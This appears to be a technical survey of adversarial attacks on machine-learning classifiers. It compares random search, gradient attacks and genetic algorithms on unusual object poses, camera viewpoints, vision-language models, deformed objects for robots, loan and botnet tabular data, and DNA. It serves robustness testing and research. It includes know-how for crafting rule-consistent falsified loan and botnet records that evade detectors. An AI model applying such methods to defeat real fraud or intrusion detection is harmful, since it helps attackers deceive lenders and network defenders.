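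Smaller changes caused errors too. Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the network recognised and changed one number at a time. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically about 8° to 10°, depending on the axis. They tried 100 random values for each number, so even smaller changes may be enough.

They also report that 99.9% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 with high confidence also fooled AlexNet. This is only weak evidence that the two networks share the same weaknesses, because AlexNet got 99.67% of random poses wrong in another of their tests. The result for YOLOv3, a program that finds objects in pictures, is more informative. It failed on 75.5% of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3, but on only 19% of the random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly.

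### Random search against two kinds of gradient

For targeted attacks, Alcorn and colleagues compared random search with two gradient-based methods. One estimated the gradient with central differences, using ordinary rendering software. The other computed it with a differentiable renderer, which smoothly approximates the discontinuous steps in rendering. They did 50 runs for each combination of object and target label, and each run started from the best of 300 random poses and had 100 iterations.

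| Method | Runs that reached the target (median) | Probability of the target label (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Estimated gradient | 92% | 0.41 |
| Differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

The estimated gradient did best on both measures but used far more queries. The method described each angle by its sine and cosine, so it had nine numbers to adjust and needed 18 queries per iteration, or 1,800 per run. Random search tried one new pose per iteration, or 100 per run, and might have done as well if it had tried 1,800.

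The differentiable renderer did worst, and Alcorn and colleagues found its gradients noisy. They warn that its results are not directly comparable with the others because its lighting and image quality differed slightly. Following a gradient worked well when it was estimated from actual changes in the picture, so this renderer's approximation probably caused its poor results.

The choice of targets favoured random search, because for each object Alcorn and colleagues used the 50 wrong labels that random search had found most often. A label that appears only in a narrow range of poses would be a harder test, and the gradient might make a bigger difference there.

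### Can restarts rescue the gradient attack?

Engstrom and colleagues report no restarts for PGD, so they arguably tested a weak version of it. Restarts would help. In the example with peaks at 6° and 22°, a random start leads to the high peak 30% of the time, so ten starts would all miss it only about 3% of the time.

On CIFAR-10, restarting PGD from ten random settings should remove most of the gap between PGD and the grid search. Ten random settings alone reduced accuracy to 20%, so an attack that checks the label at each starting point would do about as well before taking a single step. This improvement would come from the random starts, and the gradient steps could only add to it.

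Restarts also take a lot of computation here. Ten runs of 200 steps require 2,000 forward passes and 2,000 backward passes through the network, whereas the grid search requires 775 forward passes. With only three numbers to choose, a tester would do better to run the grid search first and then start PGD from the few settings with the highest loss. This could also find errors between the grid points.

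Of these experiments, Alcorn and colleagues' comes closest to testing restarts, with 50 runs for every target. If a single run succeeds 32% of the time, the chance that 50 independent runs all fail is about four in a billion, so even the worst of the three methods would eventually reach a typical target. Restarts can make up for a weaker method when many starting points lead to an error, but these results do not show what happens when very few do.

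### Why a grid fails with six numbers

A grid with 31 values for each of the six pose numbers has $31^6$ settings, or about 888 million. At 1,000 pictures per second, testing one object would take about ten days, compared with less than a second for 775 settings. The grid would also be coarse, because 31 angles over a full circle are almost 12° apart, more than the 8° to 10° rotations that were enough to fool Inception-v3.

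A tester then needs to sample poses or search them selectively, but neither requires an evolutionary algorithm. Random draws are enough when errors are common, as they were for Alcorn and colleagues and for shifts of hue and saturation. If only one pose in 100,000 causes an error, a tester needs about 460,000 random draws for a 99% chance of finding one, and a search guided by the results of earlier queries becomes much more attractive.

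### An evolution strategy for camera positions

*ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) uses an evolution strategy to find camera positions from which a classifier fails. It first trains a neural radiance field, a network that learns an object's appearance from about 100 pictures and can then draw it from new viewpoints. Drawing is differentiable, so a gradient attack was possible in principle, but computing the gradient for one picture of 400 by 400 pixels would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory.

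ViewFool keeps a centre and a spread for each of six camera parameters. In each iteration it draws 50 viewpoints around the centre, measures the classifier's loss at each and moves the centre towards those with higher loss. Suppose the centre is at 40° and two draws, at 30° and 50°, have losses of 1 and 3. The average of loss times signed distance from the centre is (1 × −10 + 3 × 10)/2 = 10, so the centre moves towards 50°. A further term rewards a wide spread, because nobody can place a real camera at exactly the chosen viewpoint.

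After 100 iterations, or 5,000 pictures per object, the viewpoint at the centre fooled ResNet-50 on 98 of 100 objects. Viewpoints drawn from around the centre fooled it 89% of the time, compared with 54% for random viewpoints. The search took about 4.5 hours per object, after 6.5 hours of training the radiance field.

The population clearly helped to find regions where most viewpoints fool the classifier, but it is less clear that it helped to find objects on which the classifier can fail. The 54% is an average over random viewpoints, whereas the 98% comes from one viewpoint chosen after 5,000 queries. If a random viewpoint had a 54% chance of fooling the classifier on every object, the best of five would succeed 98% of the time. Objects surely differ in difficulty, so the real figure would be lower. Dong and colleagues did not report the success rate for the best of 5,000 random viewpoints,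 which would have shown whether the population helped.

In a physical test, they filmed eight objects from near the chosen viewpoints. ResNet-50 mislabelled 81% to 100% of the frames for seven of them, and none for the eighth, an orange. An orange looks much the same from every side, and Alcorn and colleagues had likewise found that balls were much easier to recognise in random poses.

ViewFool's distribution of viewpoints has a single centre, so one run may settle on one harmful region and miss others. Dong and colleagues suggest running it several times or using a mixture of distributions. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) also criticises ViewFool for failing to find diverse viewpoints. Mapping an object's weak pixels raises the same problem, which VrdAttack addressed by penalising candidates for crowding together.

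Dong and colleagues used the ViewFool viewpoints to build ImageNet-V, a test set of 10,000 images. None of 40 classifiers exceeded 50% accuracy on it, although most reached 70% to 80% on ordinary views. Unusual viewpoints alone probably explain much of this drop, since ResNet-50 correctly classified only about 46% of images from random viewpoints.

### From one photograph to vision-language models

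Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, applied a similar search to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures or describe them. AdvDreamer needs only one photograph. It cuts out the object and estimates its three-dimensional form, then turns, moves or resizes it and blends it back into the background. CMA-ES searches over the six numbers that control these changes. The software has to invent the sides of the object that the photograph doesn't show, so another network scores how natural each picture looks. Among the pictures that mislead the model, the search favours the more natural ones.

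On 300 ImageNet pictures, the pose at the centre of the final distribution reduced the accuracy of OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, from 98% to 18%. Random poses reduced it to 62.6%, but this is again an average, over ten poses per picture. Random poses accounted for most of the drop in GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about pictures, which fell from 75.4% to 56.3% with random poses and to 50.3% with the chosen ones. Ruan and colleagues had searched for the chosen poses on another model, so a search on GPT-4o itself might have reduced its accuracy further.

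Some of the errors come from the generated pictures rather than the poses, so counting only those pictures would overstate how badly a model handles the poses. Ruan and colleagues filmed 12 real objects in the poses AdvDreamer had found. OpenCLIP classified none of the generated pictures correctly, but it got 51.3% of the video frames right. They attribute the gap to differences between generated and real pictures and to variation in the camera settings.

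The researchers also built a set of 215 difficult pictures and tested 13 models on it. Most scored below 50%, and Claude 3 scored 30%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about models in use in 2026.

People recognise many objects in unusual poses. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) reports that people with unlimited viewing time clearly outperformed five vision networks on such pictures. On upright objects, the networks did slightly better than people, and four of the five got every picture right. This suggests that at least some of the networks' errors on unusual poses are real failures, but a tester still has to check that people can recognise the object in each chosen pose.

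### Training on rotations and poses

Training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures raised accuracy under the grid search from 3% to 59% on CIFAR-10, but only from 31% to 33% on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues reached 69% on CIFAR-10 and 53% on ImageNet by trying ten random combinations of rotation and shift for each training picture and training on the worst. Adding a vote over the network's predictions for several slightly rotated and shifted copies of each picture raised the best results to 82% and 56%.

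Adversarial training against small pixel changes did not protect networks from the grid search. An adversarially trained digit network kept 1.2% accuracy, while the ordinary one kept 26%. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network did slightly better than the ordinary one, with 6% accuracy compared with 3%.

Errors on unusual poses are harder to fix because training on one object may not help with another. When Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on strange poses of their 30 objects, its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, the error rate was still 89.2%. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) points out that a broader remedy would need either a huge collection of photographs of objects in unusual poses or a large library of good three-dimensional models.

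### Deformed objects that make robots fail

A tester can also change the object itself. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for slightly deformed objects that robots fail to handle. A vision-language model or a person chooses a few "handle" points on the object's surface to move and other "anchor" points to hold in place, and the method smoothly bends the surface between them. This three-dimensional shape constraint is intended to keep the object, such as a screwdriver, recognisable.

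A physics simulator then measures how often the robot succeeds with each deformed object. The researchers assume that the simulator provides no gradient, so they use a population search. The search changes a random subset of the handle positions in each candidate, keeps the shapes on which the robot does worst and copies them to form the next generation. It uses selection and mutation but no crossover.

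In simulated grasping of 22 household objects, the search cut the robot's success rate by an average of 76%, which would reduce a rate of 80% to about 19%. Random deformations of the same handle points cut the success rate by 65%, so selection added 11 percentage points to the reduction. Selection reached a 50% cut after about seven iterations, compared with ten for random deformations. With a limit on how far the handles could move on average, the search still cut the success rate by 58%.

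The failures also occurred with real robots. Goel and colleagues printed two deformed plugs and tried each 40 times. The robot inserted the original plug 90% of the time, but the deformed ones only 22.5% and 55%. Grasping success fell from 80% to 30% with a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% with a screwdriver, in 20 trials each.

Goel and colleagues' retraining experiment showed that the two deformed plugs could still be inserted into their sockets. Two versions of the robot's control program, each trained further in simulation on one deformed shape, inserted the real deformed plugs 90% and 82.5% of the time. This matters because the robot would not be at fault for failing to insert a plug that no longer fit, much as an adversarial picture must still have its original label.

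## Rules between features: genetic search and gradient attack on tabular data

The figures in a falsified loan application have to be consistent with each other, just as a deformed plug has to fit its socket. If the monthly payment doesn't match the amount, interest rate and term, the lender's software can reject the application before it reaches a classifier. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi et al., 2021) presents two attacks that take such rules into account, one genetic and one based on PGD.

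The data are tables instead of images, with one row for each loan, web address or program. The case is still useful for image testing because the same researchers built both the genetic search and the gradient attack, and gave them the same explicit rules and distance limit. Some of these researchers later improved the gradient attack, which shows how much of the original gap between the two was due to the gradient attack's design.

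### Turning a rule into a number

Each column of a table is a feature, such as the number of bank accounts an applicant has open. One rule in the loan data is that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts. Its violation is max(0, open − total). If an attack raises open accounts from 9 to 12 when the total is 10, the violation is 2. Other rules translate in a similar way:

| Rule | Violation |
|---|---|
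| a is at most b | max(0, a − b) |
| a equals b | the absolute difference between a and b |
| A and B both hold | violation of A + violation of B |
| A or B holds | the smaller of the two violations |

The loan's term must also be 36 or 60 months. An application with a term of 40 months, 12 open accounts and 10 total accounts has a violation of min(4, 20) + 2 = 6. This sum gives one month the same weight as one account, so a tester usually has to rescale the features first.

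Equalities can tie several features together. For a loan $L$ with a monthly interest rate $R$ and a term of $T$ months, the monthly payment must be

$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month costs $332.14 a month over 36 months and $222.44 over 60. An attack that changes only the term therefore breaks this rule by about $110.

### MoEvA2 keeps three scores apart

The genetic attack, MoEvA2, tries to minimise three numbers for each candidate: the classifier's probability for the original class, the distance from the original record and the total violation. Suppose the population contains these candidates:

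| Candidate | Probability | Distance | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.15 | 2 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.20 | 3 |

A is better than C on all three scores, so the search can discard C. It keeps both A and B because neither is better than the other on every score. A follows the rules but doesn't fool the classifier, while B fools it but breaks a rule. A child that combines their features might follow the rules and fool the classifier. Keeping the scores separate also means the tester doesn't have to set the strength of a penalty.

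The population starts as copies of the original record, which already obeys every rule. Simonetto and colleagues found this more effective than starting from random records. Crossover swaps blocks of features between parents, and mutation changes only features an attacker could control. A candidate counts as a success only if it gets the wrong label, stays within the distance limit and has a violation of exactly zero.

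### CPGD adds the violation to the loss

The gradient attack, CPGD, follows the slope of

$$\text{loss}(f(x+d), y) - \sum_i \text{violation}_i(x+d)$$

and uses a repair step for rules whose violation is not a convex function. The two parts of this expression can pull in different directions. Suppose an application has 12 open accounts and 10 in total, and each further open account adds 3 to the classification loss, while the total has no effect on it. The violation pulls open accounts down with a slope of 1 and total accounts up with a slope of 1. The combined slopes are +2 and +1. PGD uses only their signs, so it raises both features by the same amount, and the violation stays at 2 however many steps it takes.

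The loan's term must be either 36 or 60 months. Moving from 36 towards 60 increases the violation of this rule until 48 months, so small steps tend to lead back to 36. A genetic search can change the term from 36 to 60 in one mutation. A tester using gradients could run the attack once for each term, as with the separate colour ranges for grapes.

### What the two attacks found in 2021

Simonetto and colleagues compared the attacks on two neural networks. One predicts which loans borrowers will fail to repay, and the other detects traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. They also tried plain PGD, which ignores the rules, and PGD followed by a mathematical solver that looks for a nearby record that obeys them. The table gives the share of records for which each attack produced an altered record that obeyed the rules, one that fooled the network, or one that did both.

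| Network | Attack | Obeyed the rules | Fooled the network | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% |
| Loans | PGD, then solver | 2.43% | 0% | 0% |
| Loans | CPGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| Loans | MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% |
| Botnets | PGD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Botnets | PGD, then solver | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Botnets | CPGD | 0% | 17.57% | 0% |
| Botnets | MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

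MoEvA2 easily beat the gradient attack on both networks, but apparently for different reasons. On the botnet data, PGD fooled the network every time if it didn't have to follow the rules, so the rules were the obstacle. Simonetto and colleagues suggest that the data's 360 rules produced too many conflicting gradients for CPGD.

On the loan data, PGD fooled the network on only 22% of records, even though its examples did not have to obey the rules. MoEvA2 found valid adversarial examples within the same distance limit for 97%, and any of these would also have counted as a success for PGD. Athalye and colleagues list a search beating a white-box attack as a warning sign, so the gradient attack was probably faulty. Doubling CPGD's iterations from 1,000 to 2,000 raised its success rate only from 9.85% to 10.75%.

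The other two of the study's four domains, malware and phishing addresses, appear only in tests on random forests. These classifiers combine many decision trees, so their output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. MoEvA2 succeeded on 41.51% of loans, 5.41% of botnet records, 39.30% of malware and 31.89% of phishing addresses. The abstract claims that existing attacks "fail to generate a single feasible example", but an attack by Papernot and colleagues that ignores the rules succeeded on 8.50% of the phishing addresses.

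Simonetto and colleagues also tried extra rules as a defence. They added columns that record whether exactly one of two features is at or above its average, and retrained the networks. MoEvA2's success rate fell to 80.43% on loans and 0% on botnets. However, an attacker could recompute the added columns after every change and never break the new rules. MoEvA2 had to find the right values by mutation and crossover, so the 0% may be due more to a harder search than to a more robust network.

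### A better gradient attack

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, NeurIPS 2024) presents an improved gradient attack called CAPGD. It adjusts its step size in the same way as APGD, the gradient attack in AutoAttack, and carries part of each step over into the next. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point nearby. After every step, it repairs equalities by recalculating one side, for example the monthly payment from the amount, rate and term.

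A combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first, then MoEvA2 on the records where CAPGD failed. The researchers tested the attacks on five neural-network designs for tabular data, using four datasets that cover loans, phishing addresses, botnet traffic and the survival of intensive-care patients. The table gives robust accuracy, in percent, for seven of the 20 networks, and running times in seconds.

| Data and network | Unaltered records | CPGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA | Time: CAPGD / MoEvA2 / CAA |
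|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1 / 50 / 10 |
| Loans, VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 1 / 49 / 13 |
| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 5 / 124 / 83 |
| Phishing, STG | 93.3 | 93.3 | 72.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 | 2 / 90 / 73 |
| Intensive care, TabTransformer | 75.5 | 75.2 | 48.0 | 59.2 | 45.9 | 3 / 65 / 49 |
| Botnets, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7 / 157 / 182 |
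| Botnets, STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 5 / 105 / 119 |

Outside the botnet data, CAPGD beat MoEvA2 on 10 of 15 networks and took at most 8 seconds, while MoEvA2 took at least 48. In a comparison of three attacks, CAPGD succeeded on 477 records where the other two failed, and MoEvA2 did so on 953. CAA finds both groups and usually takes less time than MoEvA2 alone, because its genetic search has fewer records left to attack.

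CPGD did so badly here partly because it ran for only ten iterations. With ten iterations, the published formula starts the step size at a tenth of the allowed distance and divides it by ten after every step. If each step is as long as the step size, as is usual, all ten together cover only a ninth of the allowed distance. In 2021 CPGD had 1,000 iterations, and its step size shrank far more slowly.

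Repair after each step mattered only for the loan data, whose rules include a formula for the monthly payment. Without repair, CAPGD reduced TabNet's accuracy on loans to 30.4% instead of 6.3%, but the results for phishing and intensive care barely changed. Without adaptive steps, TabNet's accuracy on intensive-care records was 42.3% instead of 10.2%. Much of the improvement therefore came from better gradient steps rather than better handling of the rules.

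### Rules that still stop the gradient

CAPGD found no valid adversarial examples in the botnet data, so Simonetto and colleagues tested the rules in groups. With only the 34 rules that limit average packet size to 1,500 bytes, CAPGD reduced VIME's accuracy from 95.1% to 0% and TabNet's from 96.1% to 31.4%. Another 324 rules each require one traffic statistic not to exceed another. TabNet's accuracy under attack was 43.0% when CAPGD's examples had to satisfy a tenth of these rules, 84.5% with half and 95.3% with all.

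The last two rules each require two packet totals to be equal, and each involves 90 features. Either one alone made CAPGD fail completely. The published repair step works only when one side of an equality is a single feature, but here both sides are sums. A gradient step that moves dozens of features will almost never leave two sums exactly equal.

This seems fixable. If one total is 18 packets higher than the other, moving each of the 90 features by 0.2 in the right direction makes the totals equal again. The packet-size rules can also be written as "bytes are at most 1,500 times packets", which makes all 360 rules linear. If counts don't have to be whole numbers, the valid records then form a convex set, and a solver could project onto it after every step. The 2021 test used a solver only after PGD had finished, and moving the record back also restored its correct label. If the record were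 repaired after each step, as with rising tone curves, the next gradient would be computed from the corrected record. Neither study tried this on the botnet data.

A later attack, CaFA, combines gradients with a solver. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), CaFA first takes gradient steps suited to each type of feature. If the result breaks a rule, a solver adjusts some of the features until the record is valid. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, write that CaFA finds valid examples more often than earlier attacks and changes fewer features. They could not use CaFA because its tool for extracting rules from data cannot handle as many rules as their datasets have.

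### How long to search

MoEvA2's results can depend heavily on its query budget. By default it runs for 100 generations of 100 children, or about 10,000 queries per record. With that budget, the RLN botnet network kept 94.0% accuracy under CAA, but its accuracy fell to 24.1% with 200 generations and 0% with 1,000. Two other botnet networks stayed at about 95% with 1,000 generations.

On one loan network, a longer search made CAA less effective, with accuracy under attack rising from 7.9% after 100 generations to 10.5% after 1,000. Simonetto and colleagues explain that when no candidate is worse than another on all three scores, the search still has to discard some, and it can discard a valid adversarial example. Making the population ten times larger prevented this but took 3.4 times as long. A simpler fix would be to save each valid adversarial example as soon as the search finds it.

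### Benchmarks since 2024

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used CAA to test more than 200 models and set up a public leaderboard. In its tests of networks with ordinary training, robustness to attacks that ignore the rules did not predict robustness to attacks that obey them. The main results give RLN a robust accuracy of 94.1% on botnet data, which is close to the figure that had fallen to 0% with a longer search. All the malware classifiers are reported as completely robust, but this result may only mean that both halves of CAA failed, because malware records have 24,222 features and most of them appear in every rule.

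Another reason to doubt some of the high robust accuracies is that *Constrained Adaptive Attack* measures accuracy only on the records that an attacker would want to change, such as rejected loans. A network that rejects every loan would therefore score 100%. After one type of adversarial training, three of the five intensive-care networks scored exactly 100%, possibly because they gave every patient the same label.

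Djilani and colleagues applied CAPGD and CAA to tabular foundation models, which are trained on many artificial tables and then classify new records using labelled examples. On phishing addresses, one such model, TabICL, kept 82.9% accuracy under CAPGD but only 20.2% under CAA. Genetic search seems to have been essential here, but the rules cannot have been the main obstacle for CAPGD, because it reduced TabTransformer to 9.4% accuracy on the same data under the same rules.

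TabICL's gradients are a more likely cause. Djilani and colleagues also tested TabICL on the altered records they had made to fool RLN, and its accuracy fell to 17.5%, lower than under the direct attack. CAPGD had found nearly all of those records, because adding MoEvA2 lowered RLN's accuracy only from 11.5% to 10.6%. A gradient attack on RLN therefore reduced TabICL's accuracy slightly more than gradients and genetic search together did when applied to TabICL directly.

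Newer tools do not always check rules between features. *TabAttackBench* (2025) compares attacks by how often they succeed and how noticeable their changes are. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a tool that rounds whole-number features and ensures that each record has exactly one value for each category. It would still accept an application with 12 open accounts out of a total of 10. AURORA also gives less weight to unrealistic examples instead of excluding them, so invalid records can affect its robustness score. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a simplified version of constrained PGD and recommends comparing it with the full CAPGD and CAA in future work.

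### Plausible edits to DNA

Genetic algorithms can also search for small changes to DNA. In *Enhancing Genomic Foundation Model Robustness through Iterative Black-Box Adversarial Training* (2025), Krishnan and Rangarajan attacked a classifier based on DNABERT-2, a network trained on DNA from many species. The classifier predicts whether 300 DNA letters form a promoter, a region that helps switch a gene on. The search favoured swaps between A and G or between C and T, which are common in evolution. The researchers also tried to preserve known short patterns and the share of letters that are G or C. Each favoured swap changes the number of Gs and Cs by one, so to keep their share exactly constant, every swap that adds a G or C must be paired with one that removes a G or C.

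With two or three changed letters, the attack succeeded on 20% to 50% of sequences, depending on the target and the round of training. Krishnan and Rangarajan also counted a large fall in the classifier's confidence as a success, so fewer sequences may have received a wrong label. They assume the edits preserve the promoter's function but did not test this in a laboratory.

They did not compare the search with any other attack. With only the favoured swaps, a sequence has 300 possible single edits and 44,850 possible pairs, so a tester could try them all. Three edits allow about 4.5 million combinations, so a guided search would save many more queries there.

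### Applying this to images

Image tests can also have rules like these. Suppose an attack may change every pixel slightly but must keep the picture's average brightness the same. This single equality involves every pixel, much like the packet totals. If PGD only subtracts a penalty from its loss, it will rarely satisfy the rule exactly, and a genetic algorithm that builds the rule into its encoding will look far better. A fair comparison needs a version of PGD that subtracts the average change from every pixel after each step and repeats this correction if clipping changes the average again.

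The loan data show how much the choice of gradient attack can matter. CPGD did much worse than MoEvA2 in 2021, but in 2024, with different networks and a larger distance limit, CAPGD beat MoEvA2 on two of the five loan networks and came within 0.1 percentage points of it on another. A tester who sees a gap as large as in 2021 should first run PGD without the constraint. If PGD still fails on records where the genetic search succeeded, the steps, starting points or gradients need attention. If unconstrained PGD succeeds, the tester should improve the projection or encoding, then run the genetic search on the records that the improved attack still cannot break.

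## Generated test images and whether people accept them

Nobody has a formula for what makes a picture a recognisable 3, whereas a lender can write down the rules that make a loan application consistent. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran an evolutionary search without a rule to keep pictures recognisable, and it produced pictures that meant nothing to people but that classifiers labelled with near certainty. Later researchers have mostly searched through a generator, a neural network that produces realistic pictures. This makes recognisable results much more likely, but someone still has to check the pictures because a generator can produce a picture of the wrong thing.

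### Confident labels for meaningless pictures

Nguyen and colleagues used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best candidate found so far for each of many goals, in this case the classifier's classes. The search mutated a randomly chosen picture from its collection and ran the classifier on the result. If the new picture scored higher for any class than that class's current best, it replaced that picture.

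The evolved pictures used two encodings. The direct encoding has one number per pixel for digits and three per pixel for ImageNet, and starts from random noise. The indirect encoding is a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Applying a bell-shaped function to the horizontal position, for example, makes the picture symmetrical, and a sine wave makes a pattern repeat. Evolution chooses the network's functions, connections and weights.

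| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet, MNIST | Indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The images generated for the digit classes looked like static or a few bars. The direct encoding did much worse on ImageNet, though it reached 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes.

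The indirect encoding can draw recognisable things. People had used it on the website PicBreeder to evolve pictures by picking the ones they liked, and AlexNet often gave these a fitting label. Nguyen and colleagues hoped to get recognisable pictures when they selected by the classifier's score instead, but the search only had to produce features that distinguished a class from the others. Its "baseball" was red stitching on a white background.

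These pictures have no correct label, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. A digit classifier must assign one of ten digits even to static. The experiment therefore shows that high confidence is poor evidence that a picture belongs to any class, but it gives little evidence of how well the classifier reads real digits. Following the gradient also produced mostly unrecognisable pictures that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence, so the result did not depend on evolution.

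Nguyen and colleagues added a class for generated images that had fooled the network, then retrained it. On MNIST this didn't help, even after 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet it cut the network's median confidence in such images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder images in the new class, so it had partly learned to detect the style of the encoding.

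### Evolving a generator's code

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a short list of random numbers, the code $z$, into a picture. The discriminator is trained to distinguish the generator's pictures from real ones. A conditional GAN also takes a class as input, so a tester can use it to generate, for example, an image of the digit 3.

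*Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm to search for codes that an image generator turns into pictures that confuse a classifier. The codes have 100 numbers for MNIST and 80 for CIFAR-10, far fewer than the 784 and 3,072 pixel values. Each parent is the best of three randomly chosen candidates, and crossover swaps a stretch of code between two parents. After mutation, the generator draws the requested class from each new code, and the classifier's probabilities determine the code's fitness.

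The study compares two fitness functions. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest probabilities and $p_k$ is the probability of the requested class, they are

$$f_1 = 1 - p_1, \qquad f_2 = \big(1 - (p_1 - p_2)\big) + (1 - p_k)$$

Suppose the tester has asked for a 3 and the search has produced these pictures:

| Picture | Probability of 3 | Probability of 9 | Probability of 5 | $f_1$ | $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
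| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 1.94 |

Both functions rank C highest, for which the classifier's answer is split between two wrong digits. They also rank A, which the classifier labels correctly, above B, which it confidently gets wrong. Rewarding a split answer is a questionable aim for a robustness test, because people may well be unable to read such a picture either. Square Attack's margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, would favour B.

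### What the 75% counts

With $f_2$, the classifier mislabelled 35% of the digits and 75% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. With $f_1$, it mislabelled 24% and 58%. These are shares of all the pictures that the search generated, 1.5 million digits and about four million objects for each fitness function. They can't be compared with GenAttack's 96.5% on CIFAR-10, which is the share of attacked photographs for which it reached its target.

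The difference matters because a genetic algorithm makes new images from its most successful ones. If a run finds an error in generation 50 and spends the next 350 generations producing variants of it, most of its images count as successes, but the tester has learned about only one weakness. A search that found one error for each class and then stopped would have a per-image success rate close to zero. The actual search found errors for all ten digits and all ten kinds of object, so its success rate by class was 100%.

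The number of mislabelled pictures also varied widely between digits, which the totals don't show. With $f_2$, the search produced 108,399 mislabelled threes and 1,698 mislabelled nines. If the pictures were divided equally among the digits, about 72% of the threes and 1% of the nines were mislabelled.

Many of the errors are weak, especially with $f_1$. Only 27% of the mislabelled aeroplanes that $f_1$ found received a wrong label with a probability above one half, compared with 74% for $f_2$.

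As a baseline, Nesmachnow and Toutouh ran a local search that mutates one candidate and restarts after 1,000 evaluations without improvement. With $f_2$ and the same number of evaluations, the genetic algorithm produced 523,273 mislabelled digits and the local search 410,017. On CIFAR-10, the counts were 2,990,348 and 2,193,465. Nesmachnow and Toutouh report improvements of 21.64% and 26.65%, calculated as shares of the genetic algorithm's counts. Relative to the baseline, the improvements are 28% and 36%.

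Even so, counting pictures puts the local search at a disadvantage. Each restart begins with random codes, which the classifier presumably labels correctly more often, so restarting lowers the count even when it leads to a new kind of error. Counting clearly different errors would be fairer. Nesmachnow and Toutouh also don't report how often the classifier mislabels pictures from random codes, so it is unclear how much of the 75% comes from the search and how much from a generator that sometimes fails to produce the requested picture.

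### Who decides the correct label?

In this study, the correct label is the class requested from the generator. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that all the pictures had high visual quality and that people could classify them correctly, but they describe no test with people. The four experiments produced more than six million errors, and looking at each for one second would take about 72 days without a break.

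A generator set to produce a 3 might close the upper and lower curves so far that people see an 8. If the classifier labels the image "8", it is correct, and the fault lies in the test's expected label. The fitness functions do not discourage this, and $f_2$ encourages it by favouring a low probability for the requested class.

The search may also move away from the codes on which the generator was trained. Each number in those codes came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so values beyond 3 were rare. If every mutation adds a new random amount of the same typical size, a number that has mutated ten times will typically lie about 3.3 from zero. The generator was trained on few such codes and may produce an odd image. A tester can prevent this by limiting the values or penalising codes that lie far from zero.

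Suppose a search generates 100 pictures meant to show a requested class, and the classifier gives 75 of them a different label. If people accept 60 of those 75 as valid pictures of the requested class, the test has shown only 60 failures. Of the other 15, perhaps nine are unrecognisable and six show a different class, which the classifier may have named correctly.

The error rate isn't necessarily 60%, because some of the remaining 25 pictures may be invalid too. If people accept 20 of those, the classifier got 60 of 80 valid pictures wrong, which is 75% again. The tester should also check the 25 for mistakes counted as correct answers. For example, if the generator drew an 8 instead of the requested 3 and the classifier answered "3", the automatic count includes that answer as correct.

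In *Generating Adversarial Examples through Latent Space Exploration of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Clare and Correia (2023) use a genetic algorithm to search for images on the border between those the GAN's discriminator classifies as real and those it classifies as generated. The fitness function doesn't use the image classifier, which is only used to check the results afterwards. They report that 82% of their examples succeeded against networks from earlier research. Nesmachnow and Toutouh credit them with 25–30% on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but Clare and Correia's experiments used MNIST. Nesmachnow and Toutouh's claimed improvement over that work is therefore doubtful.

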